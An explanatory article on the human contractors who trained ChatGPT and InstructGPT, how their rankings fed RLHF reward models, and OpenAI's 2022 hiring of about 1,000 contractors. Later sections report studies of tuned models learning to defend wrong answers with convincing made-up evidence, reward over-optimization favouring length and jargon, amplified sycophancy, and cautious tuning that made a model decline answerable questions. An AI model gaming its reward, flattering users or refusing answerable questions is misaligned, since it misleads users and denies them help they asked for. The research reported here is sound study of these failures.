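# The human AI trainers behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's hiring of about 1,000 contractors

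## Who the trainers were and how they were chosen

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It is built on a language model, a program that continues text, which OpenAI trained further on the work of people it called "human AI trainers". These trainers wrote example conversations for the model to imitate and ranked its answers from best to worst. OpenAI has described their tasks but has published almost nothing about who they were. The most detailed record of such workers covers about 40 contractors who did the same kind of job for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from early 2022 that was trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reused InstructGPT's training data for ChatGPT.

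### Why a language model needs people

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. According to OpenAI's 2023 post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason at this stage, along with some of the biases in the text. This training alone does not produce a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation of a request may not be an answer.

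Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments, none of them about a frog. On a web page that would be a perfectly good continuation, since one writing exercise often follows another. InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3, wrote the story. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

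People help train the model in two ways. In a demonstration, a person writes the answer or conversation that a good assistant would have produced, and OpenAI trains the model to reproduce it, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In a ranking, the model generates several answers to the same prompt and a person orders them from best to worst. OpenAI uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts people's preference. OpenAI then trains the language model further to produce answers that score highly. This use of people's judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

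The choice of raters matters because the model generalizes from their ratings. According to OpenAI, its staff cannot foresee everything a user might type, so they write guidelines for a few broad categories, raters use them to rate sample outputs, and the model extends the pattern to new inputs. A preference the raters share can therefore appear in answers none of them saw.

### What OpenAI has published about ChatGPT's trainers

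OpenAI (2022) described the trainers in two short paragraphs of the post that launched ChatGPT. For the demonstrations, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. For the rankings, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The post does not give the trainers' number, countries or wages, or name any vendor (an outside firm that supplies contractors or their work). Its acknowledgments list dozens of people but identify none as a trainer.

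Eleven weeks later OpenAI added a little about the people who rated outputs, whom it now called "reviewers". They followed the company's guidelines and could raise questions in weekly meetings. OpenAI released part of those guidelines, the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics, among other things. OpenAI also wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, because their makeup could be a source of bias, but it does not appear to have published any.

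*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. OpenAI took part with a report on its o3 model. Three of the questions ask where data that people create for training comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and how and where they work. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the center behind the index, all three entries read "Not disclosed".

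The last of those questions covers pay, any country with at least a quarter of the workers, and labor protections. A company could have earned the point by stating that it did not know. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI scored at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosures about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. These entries concern a 2025 model, so they are evidence of OpenAI's general practice but not direct evidence about the 2022 workforce. They do show that people were still contributing, because OpenAI's description of o3's training data mentions material from "human trainers".

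OpenAI has not disclosed how many people trained ChatGPT, their countries, their pay, which firms supplied them or how it selected them. eBusiness Weekly reported in 2023 that the company does not name the firms that prepare its data. News reports provide some details. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) found workers in Kenya who labeled toxic text, and a January 2023 news report described about 1,000 remote contractors.

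### The InstructGPT labelers

Ouyang and colleagues were much more forthcoming about InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a vendor, and called them labelers. Earlier RLHF work on language had mostly dealt with summarizing text. This time most of the prompts came from customers and could touch on almost anything, including sensitive and controversial subjects. The researchers wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output, and they judged candidates on four criteria:

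1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers assembled prompts and answers, some of them likely to provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political, for instance. They marked the sensitive ones themselves and measured how often a candidate's marks matched theirs.
2. Ranking answers. Candidates ordered several model answers to real customer prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the result with their own ordering.
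3. Writing answers to sensitive prompts. Candidates replied to a small set of prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
4. Knowledge of groups and topics. Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The fourth criterion had no score, so they used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized data.

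Three of the four criteria measure how closely a candidate agrees with OpenAI's researchers. That is a reasonable way to find careful workers, but it also screens out careful people who disagree. A candidate with a different idea of what counts as offensive would have lost marks on the first criterion, even if they applied that idea consistently. The fourth criterion instead favors a team with broad coverage. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire by demographic category, so they asked candidates to assess their own competence. The paper describes no test of these self-assessments.

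To find out who the labelers were, the researchers sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly 90% had a degree, and more than a third had a master's. There were similar numbers of men and women. The respondents said they were mostly content with the job, including the pay.

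The group is so small that 22% is four people. Roughly half the team did not answer, and nothing indicates whether they resembled those who did. The paper describes the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos together make up 39% of respondents. The description fits the nationality figures only if Bangladesh is counted as Southeast Asian. Nationality can differ from residence, though, and the researchers may have been describing the whole team.

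New labelers went through onboarding and received detailed written instructions for each task. They could ask the researchers about unclear cases in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few dozen people working full-time. The instructions changed during the project. Labelers had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations. A labeler's rankings therefore reflected both personal judgment and rules that OpenAI's staff had written and could change.

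### How far the labelers stand for ChatGPT's trainers

The 40 or so people in the InstructGPT group also produced some of ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue form and mixed it with the trainers' new conversations. It used the same methods for both models, with small differences in data collection.

At least one of these labelers also seems to have worked on ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues thank their labelers by name, in a list of 40 entries that repeats one name and includes Alexej Savreux. NBC News later interviewed two OpenAI contractors who had helped train the system behind ChatGPT, one of them an Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City. The name is unusual enough that this is very probably the same man.

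One worker belonged to both groups, but that doesn't show the groups were alike. OpenAI has not said how much of the mixed dataset came from InstructGPT and how much was new, or whether the people who wrote the new conversations passed the same four criteria or came through the same vendors. The tasks also differed, since an InstructGPT labeler typically wrote or ranked answers to a prompt, while a ChatGPT trainer might invent an entire exchange with access to a model's suggestions. A chat room that works for 40 people would also be hard to run the same way for 1,000. The survey percentages describe only 19 InstructGPT labelers and can't be reliably applied to ChatGPT's trainers as a whole.

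### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They explain where those preferences come from in section 5.2 of their paper.

The labelers shaped the model by writing demonstrations and ranking its outputs. They were paid to do this under a particular employer's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues count all of this among the influences on the labelers' preferences. The researchers also shaped the model by writing those instructions and settling edge cases. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because the model was trained on their prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist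 that had started with OpenAI's own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. They add that no single system could match everyone's preferences, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the model had simply absorbed the quirks of 40 individuals. First, they hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors, without screening them or using their work for training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team. Second, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, against 72.4% for labelers whose rankings had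 been in the training data. This small drop is good evidence that the model picked up something common to the labelers. But everyone in both tests came from the same labor market, so the results don't show whether people who have never done gig work would agree.

Members of the team also often disagreed, with two labelers giving the same judgment about 73% of the time. The unscreened newcomers agreed with one another slightly more often, about 77%, so the screening did not produce an especially unanimous group. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons. A different labeler might well have judged roughly a quarter of these differently, and the training data would not record the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues point out that even an average of all views may be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of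 labelers from that group might deserve extra weight.

Some of the raters' own preferences showed in ChatGPT's answers. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), OpenAI staff discuss the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which nobody had put in explicitly but which raters ranked highly. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI recalled that the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also began to favor what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you're not. OpenAI also blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

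Evidence about political and social opinions is more indirect. OpenAI Forum's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect* found that some models tuned on human feedback lean left, and that current language models poorly reflect the opinions of certain groups, including widowed people and those aged 65 and over. None of the surveyed InstructGPT labelers was over 64, which fits the finding about older people. The link is weak, however, because only 19 labelers responded and the internet text that the models learned from first could produce the same gap.

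OpenAI has since looked beyond its contractors for views on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out the behavior it wants. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised it to address some of the disagreements. Such a survey can change the rules trainers work under, but OpenAI and its vendors still choose the trainers.

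## How demonstrations and rankings became ChatGPT's behavior

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its initial training on text in early 2022. The model then learned to reply as an assistant from the trainers' demonstrations, and learned which replies people preferred from their rankings. OpenAI has described this process only in outline, but it has published the formulas and dataset sizes for InstructGPT, which it trained in nearly the same way.

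### Writing the conversations

OpenAI has not said how often trainers kept model-suggested text in their replies, so some of these human demonstrations may be partly machine-written. The InstructGPT data that OpenAI mixed in was easy to recast as dialogue because its demonstrations were usually a prompt and an answer.

The InstructGPT prompts also came from more than one source. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues first had labelers write some. The labelers made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses customers had described in their waitlist applications. Later, most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

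In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI adjusts the model to make the words the trainer wrote more probable, given the conversation so far. This mostly changes how the model uses abilities it already has. John Schulman of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT's raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, but his colleague Liam Fedus said the conversational data had made a big positive difference.

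### Ranking the answers

Trainers next ranked alternative versions of the chatbot's messages. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told MIT Technology Review that some of the company's aims for the answers, such as being helpful and truthful, carried over from InstructGPT. Others were specific to a chatbot: ChatGPT should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, make clear that it is an AI system, and refuse when a user asks for something it isn't supposed to do. At launch, however, ChatGPT usually guessed what the user meant by an unclear request instead of asking, according to OpenAI.

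Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) describes a task from the worker's side. An anonymous contractor at Invisible Technologies, one of OpenAI's vendors, demonstrated it for the outlet, which had verified the contractor's identity and employment:

1. The contractor opens a task, such as having a conversation about a random topic with browsing disabled, and enters a query.
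2. The model generates four responses. For each one, the contractor marks the types of error in it, such as factual mistakes, bad grammar or harassment.
3. The contractor grades each response from 1 to 7, where 7 means "basically perfect".
4. The contractor writes an ideal response and submits the task, which goes to OpenAI and to quality checkers at Invisible.

A task like this can produce both kinds of training data, since the grades imply an order and the ideal response serves as a demonstration. This is one person's account from April 2023, so it is better evidence about the data OpenAI was gathering for later models than about the original ChatGPT. Still, the task closely resembles the InstructGPT procedure, in which labelers also graded each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked yes or no for a list of problems, such as harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers, and the researchers encouraged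 ties when two seemed about equally good.

### Turning rankings into a score

The model produces far more answers during training than people could ever rank, so OpenAI relies on the reward model's scores instead. For InstructGPT, the researchers adjusted the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average over pairs of −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model's score is r(preferred) for the answer a labeler ranked higher and r(rejected) for the other. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the gap r(preferred) − r(rejected) into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the higher-ranked answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm (−log) of this probability, so it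 is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the labeler's actual choice and large when it scored the other answer higher.

Suppose a labeler ranks four answers, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. If the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, its order matches the labeler's, and the average loss over the six pairs of answers is about 0.207. If it swaps the middle two scores, so that B gets 0 and C gets 1, the average loss rises to about 0.374.

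| Pair (preferred, rejected) | Gap, right order | Loss | Gap, B and C swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.313 | 2 | 0.127 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.313 |
| A, D | 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 0.049 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.313 | −1 | 1.313 |
| B, D | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.313 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.313 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Average | | 0.207 | | 0.374 |

The whole increase comes from the pair B and C, because the other five losses still add up to the same total. Training would raise B's score and lower C's until their order matched the labeler's.

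Only gaps between scores matter here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Each answer appears in several pairs, and when they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together.

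The loss doesn't include labelers' reasons for preferring an answer. If labelers choose longer answers for their additional useful detail, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for that detail or just for length.

### Tuning the chatbot

OpenAI then used the reward model to train the chatbot with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. For InstructGPT, the language model answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgments.

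A reward model is only reliable for answers fairly similar to those that people ranked. If the chatbot could chase the score freely, it might find odd text that scores well and that nobody would like. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the one that had learned from demonstrations:

reward = r(answer) − β × log( probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model )

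The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If both models are equally likely to write an answer, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the tuned model gives each one twice the probability that the starting model did, the penalty is 200 × log 2 × 0.02, or about 2.8 points. That is nearly the gap between the best and worst answers in the example above. The tuned model can still change a lot, but only where the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

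Tuning also made InstructGPT worse on some standard tests, including translation from French. The researchers reversed most of the decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the tuning.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI went through the process several times. Repeating it lets trainers rank the improved model's answers, which may have faults that the earlier model's answers didn't. With InstructGPT, most rankings covered answers from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

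### What the method achieved for InstructGPT

| InstructGPT, 2022 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts with demonstrations | about 13,000 |
| Prompts with rankings | about 33,000 |
| Answers ranked per prompt | 4 to 9 |
| Agreement between labelers | 72.6% |
| Reward-model accuracy on familiar labelers | 72.4% |
| Reward-model accuracy on held-out labelers | 69.6% |
| Labelers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters | 85% |

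These figures are not for ChatGPT, whose launch post gives no equivalents. About 40 people ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings it was trained on about as often as a second labeler would have agreed with them, so it probably could not have improved much without more consistent labels.

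The 85% figure drops to 71% if GPT-3 gets a prompt with examples that help it follow instructions. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the two training stages took less than 2% of the computing power needed for GPT-3's original training. But the labelers worked for OpenAI and followed its instructions, so their preferences mainly show that the method produced the kind of answers OpenAI had asked for.

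### Instructions to the raters

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation. Labelers were to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with truthfulness and harmlessness counting for more than helpfulness in most tasks. They could still rank a much more helpful answer first if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that labelers ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

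The training labels had instead put helpfulness first. The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them raised hard design questions, such as when the model should refuse. They said the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

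Instructions to labelers can also affect a model too strongly. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

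OpenAI said in February 2023 that the guidelines for ChatGPT's reviewers ranged from specific rules, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broader ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. The guidelines also told reviewers not to favor any political group. CIO Dive, a trade publication, dates the part that OpenAI released to July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's launch. *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide* (2023), a blog post on timboucher.ca, includes a line saying that the assistant should provide an argument for using more fossil fuels, without qualifiers, if a user asks for one, so the rule against taking positions evidently did not stop the model from arguing a side on request.

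OpenAI promised reviewers clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures. Fifteen months later, it released the first draft of its Model Spec with the post *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024).

### Facts that the trainer knew and the model did not

Demonstrations can teach a model to make up facts, and better-written instructions can't easily fix this. Suppose a trainer answers a question about a small museum by giving the year it opened. If the model never picked up that date from its training text, the demonstration pushes it to state a year it has no basis for. Over many examples, it can learn to state a year confidently whenever someone asks for one. OpenAI lists this among the reasons ChatGPT makes up plausible answers, explaining that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. Training the model to be more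 cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

Rankings only partly help because, as OpenAI acknowledged, this stage had no source of truth, so an error that raters miss can score as well as a correct answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which models tuned on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing made-up or selective evidence. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly any more correct.

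On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where errors are easy to see, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeler can check a summary against the text on the screen, without the research needed to verify a claim about the wider world.

### Longer answers

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on the trainers' preference for longer answers and on over-optimization, in which a model keeps raising its score past the point where the score tracks quality. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, by contrast, had warned against "overly long or rambling answers". It isn't clear whether ChatGPT's trainers saw the same warning, or whether the InstructGPT labelers saw it while producing training data.

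Later research with other raters also links length to ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 responses rated on a 100-point scale by 1,396 people, who had first said how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal language, but among answers to the same prompt, these features were at least as closely correlated with the ratings as simple text measures of the qualities it had asked about. These are only correlations, and half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so length may partly reflect useful detail. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight.

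*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic and found that people chose longer answers consistently but only by a modest margin. Training can exaggerate a small preference, so the final model can still be much wordier.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this exaggeration in four public reward models. In a sample of the human choices used to train those models, annotators picked the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. The researchers then rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery while changing as little else as possible. On average, the correlation between these five features and people's choices was −0.12, a slight dislike, while the correlation with the reward models' choices was +0.36.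 People and reward models mostly agreed about lists, but on jargon and vagueness the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time.

Extra training examples that penalized these features reduced the overall disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Removing the reward for length is riskier because people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two such corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

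### Stock phrases

Raters liked the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which helped make ChatGPT use it habitually. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether the same could happen with single words. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one before and one after training on human preferences (along with other tuning), and listed the words that the later version used much more often, such as "underscore" and "nuanced". They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts of similar length and content. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

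The researchers had to discard nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and abstracts containing "nuanced" did worse than the abstracts they were compared with. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about ChatGPT. Still, even a preference this small could matter, because tuning can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula for a perfectly optimized model. The starting probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. If the starting model is equally likely to write either abstract, then with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the tuned model would favor the preferred one by roughly 120 to 1. Real training only approximates this limit, and the calculation combines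 numbers from different experiments, but it explains how a preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves could dominate a model's writing.

The effect probably extends beyond word choice. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the sameness of tuned models' writing partly to raters who favor familiar text.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, selecting more strongly for high scores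 made the model agree more often. On the rest, it made the model agree less often, so optimization can also strengthen honesty, depending on what the reward model has learned. Overall, a model was more sycophantic after tuning with PPO than before.

Whether raters like flattery itself is less certain. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time. A rater who shares the user's misconception may also reward agreement without meaning to. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this happens most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. In the Invisible contractor's task, one person entered the query and graded all four responses.

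Having several people judge each answer would catch individual quirks but not a bias they share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. If all the raters are rushed, they may well agree with one another, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual agreement checks then fail to remove the bias.

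## The hiring of about 1,000 contractors and the code explanations

Much of what is known about the contractors OpenAI hired after the InstructGPT labelers comes from Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023), published on 27 January, two months after ChatGPT's launch. It reported that OpenAI had hired roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, of whom about 600 labeled data and about 400 were programmers. Some of the programmers were probably explaining their code in plain English for a model to learn from.

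### What Semafor reported

The claims in the report have quite different kinds of backing.

| Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI took on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe | Unnamed "people familiar with the matter" |
| About 60% did data labeling and 40% were programmers creating data about software engineering | No separate source, so presumably the same people |
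| An outsourcing agency was looking for a Python developer for OpenAI | A job listing in Spanish |
| Applicants had to explain their code in writing | An anonymous developer who took the test |
| OpenAI was building a dataset of code with human explanations | An inference by Semafor and the developer |
| OpenAI had 375 staff | Its chief executive, Sam Altman |

The figure of 1,000 therefore comes from people whose names and positions Semafor did not give. OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring practices. Other coverage does not independently confirm the number. A newsletter by Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) carried the same text on the same day, and Business Insider credited Semafor's sources when it repeated the figure in April. Business Insider also called all 1,000 people data-labeling contractors, which leaves out the programmers.

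The line Semafor quoted from the job listing describes the employer only as "a well-established company" that wants to provide world-class AI technology, so the listing is evidence about OpenAI only if Semafor identified the client correctly. The listing also suggests that an agency may have done some of the recruiting. If so, some of "OpenAI's contractors" may have had their contracts with the agency and never dealt with OpenAI directly.

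Altman's figure of 375 did not appear to include contractors. The 400 or so programmers alone would have outnumbered the staff, and the full group of about 1,000 contractors was more than two and a half times the size of the staff. But the figures are not directly comparable, because Altman gave the company's size at one moment, while Semafor's sources counted everyone hired over half a year. Some of those contractors may have left by January, and others may have worked only a few hours a week.

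OpenAI had relied on contractors before this, including for InstructGPT. Semafor quoted another paper, from 2022, in which OpenAI researchers thanked their contractors for data that was "essential for training the models".

### The coding test

The most specific evidence about the programmers comes from a software developer in South America who had taken a coding test for OpenAI. It lasted five hours and was unpaid. He worked through a series of assignments, each with two parts:

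1. He read a coding problem and explained in written English how he would approach it.
2. He wrote a solution.

OpenAI told him that if he found a bug, he should explain the problem and how to correct it, not simply fix it.

The developer was an applicant whom OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected when he spoke to Semafor, and he asked to remain anonymous to protect his chances of future work. He had taken the test but never done the job, so he was guessing when he said that OpenAI "most likely" wanted "a very specific kind of training data", with a person's thinking laid out step by step. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the report, also said only that OpenAI "appears to be building" such a dataset.

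The test alone could have been ordinary screening. Employers often ask programmers to talk through a problem to see whether they understand the code or have copied it.

Still, the guess was probably right. Semafor reported separately that the programmers were creating data to teach OpenAI's models software engineering. An employer who only wanted working software would also have little reason to require a written explanation of every bug. Semafor did not report whether OpenAI kept the applicants' answers, so it is unclear whether their five hours of unpaid work also became training data.

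### What explanations add to scraped code

OpenAI had previously trained its models on code scraped from GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers store and share their work. Suppose a program on GitHub is meant to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its author made a mistake and later corrected it, so a model trained on the current version sees only this:

`total = sum(range(1, n + 1))`

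A contractor who followed the instructions in the test would also write something like this:

> The original line used range(1, n), which in Python stops just before n. For n = 4, it added 1, 2 and 3 and gave 6 instead of 10. Changing the end of the range to n + 1 includes the last number.

The scraped line shows correct code, and the explanation adds the symptom, the cause and the reason the change works. A model needs that information to find the same kind of mistake in a program that was not in its training data.

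The order of the test's two parts may also matter. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so if supervised fine-tuning has trained it to describe an approach first, the description can guide the code that follows. Such data is also useful for a chatbot because people who ask about code often want to know why it works.

GitHub also holds comments, documentation and long arguments about bugs, so scraped data contains some reasoning. But programmers write these for colleagues who already know the project, and many corrections come with only a note like "fix bug". A company that pays people to explain every step can rely on getting the reasoning along with the code.

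### How far the contractors can be tied to ChatGPT

The six months before the report began around late July 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November, about two thirds of the way through. If OpenAI had hired at a steady pace, nearly 700 of the 1,000 contractors would have started before the launch. However, Semafor gave no monthly figures, and someone who started in mid-November could hardly have affected the first version.

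Semafor also did not report which contractors worked on the chatbot. It described data labeling as creating sets of images, audio clips and other information for training AI tools "or autonomous vehicles". OpenAI did not make autonomous vehicles, so this looks like a general definition rather than an account of what these 600 people did. Some may well have worked on images or sound, because OpenAI also had an image generator and a speech recognition system. Others may have written and ranked conversations, as ChatGPT's trainers did, but the report mentions neither writing nor ranking them.

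The programmers could have mattered to ChatGPT even when nobody was asking it about code. According to a later Semafor article, OpenAI had found that adding computer code to the data for GPT-3 improved the model's ability to reason. In early 2022, Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the staffing firm Turing, went to OpenAI's office expecting to pitch his firm's software engineers, but the researchers he met wanted data. They asked whether he could assemble a large group of programmers to complete software tasks, so that OpenAI could train its next model, GPT-4, on the results. Siddharth recalled a "crazy high spike" in how much data they wanted and how soon.

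A former OpenAI employee told Semafor that Turing's work was important to the jump in performance the public first saw in ChatGPT. Turing states in its company history that OpenAI came to it in 2022 for ChatGPT coding data. Heath (2026) repeats this in *What comes after the AI coding boom* when introducing an interview with Siddharth, but that is probably not independent confirmation.

This is the closest public link between paid programmers and ChatGPT, but the GPT-3.5 model behind the chatbot finished its initial training in early 2022, at about the time of the meeting. Turing's code would probably have arrived too late for that stage and could have reached ChatGPT only through later tuning. Much of it may have gone into GPT-4, as the researchers had said they intended. The order also came months before the hiring that Semafor reported in 2023. Neither Semafor article identifies Turing's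 programmers as the 400 or so in the earlier report, though some of them may be the same people.

### Invisible Technologies and the cuts of March 2023

The evidence for the conversational side of the work is better and comes mainly from Invisible Technologies, which had been digitizing restaurant menus for the delivery firm DoorDash. Its founder, Francis Pedraza, said in Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* that OpenAI got in touch in the spring of 2022 because an early version of ChatGPT made things up and "you couldn't trust the answer". He said OpenAI needed a partner to provide reinforcement learning with human feedback.

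Pedraza's account is more useful than most of the evidence about the 1,000 contractors because he spoke on the record and named the product. But he had an interest in linking his firm to ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. A Forbes profile carried by Magzter gives the same account of false answers in what became ChatGPT's underlying model, but it also quotes Pedraza and may rely on his memory. The profile reports that Invisible's annual revenue grew from $3 million in 2020 to $134 million after OpenAI and other technology companies signed up.

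If Pedraza has the date right, OpenAI was looking for outside trainers some months before Semafor's six-month period began. The hiring in the second half of 2022 would then have expanded an effort already under way.

By early 2023, hundreds of Invisible's contractors worked on OpenAI's models under the title "advanced AI data trainers", according to internal Slack messages that Business Insider obtained. Besides writing and grading answers, they checked conversations between the AI and its users for messages that might be illegal, private, offensive or full of errors. Some worked on the models' coding skills and others on creative writing. Semafor's split between labelers and programmers therefore seems too simple, since one vendor supplied both kinds of work under a single job title.

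Invisible had cut 31 of these contractors by 16 March 2023. Business Insider obtained a recording of a staff meeting at which two managers gave reasons:

- Kamron Palizban, vice president of operations, said that OpenAI wanted fewer contractors because its business needs had changed. Many of those cut had been on projects that did not give OpenAI a high enough return on investment.
- Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager, said that Invisible had made the choice using measures such as "quality" and "throughput". Some of those who lost their places were still in training and had not qualified.

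These explanations are consistent if OpenAI decided on the reduction and Invisible chose whom to let go. Many of the 31 could also move to another OpenAI team, so fewer than 31 may have stopped working on OpenAI's models.

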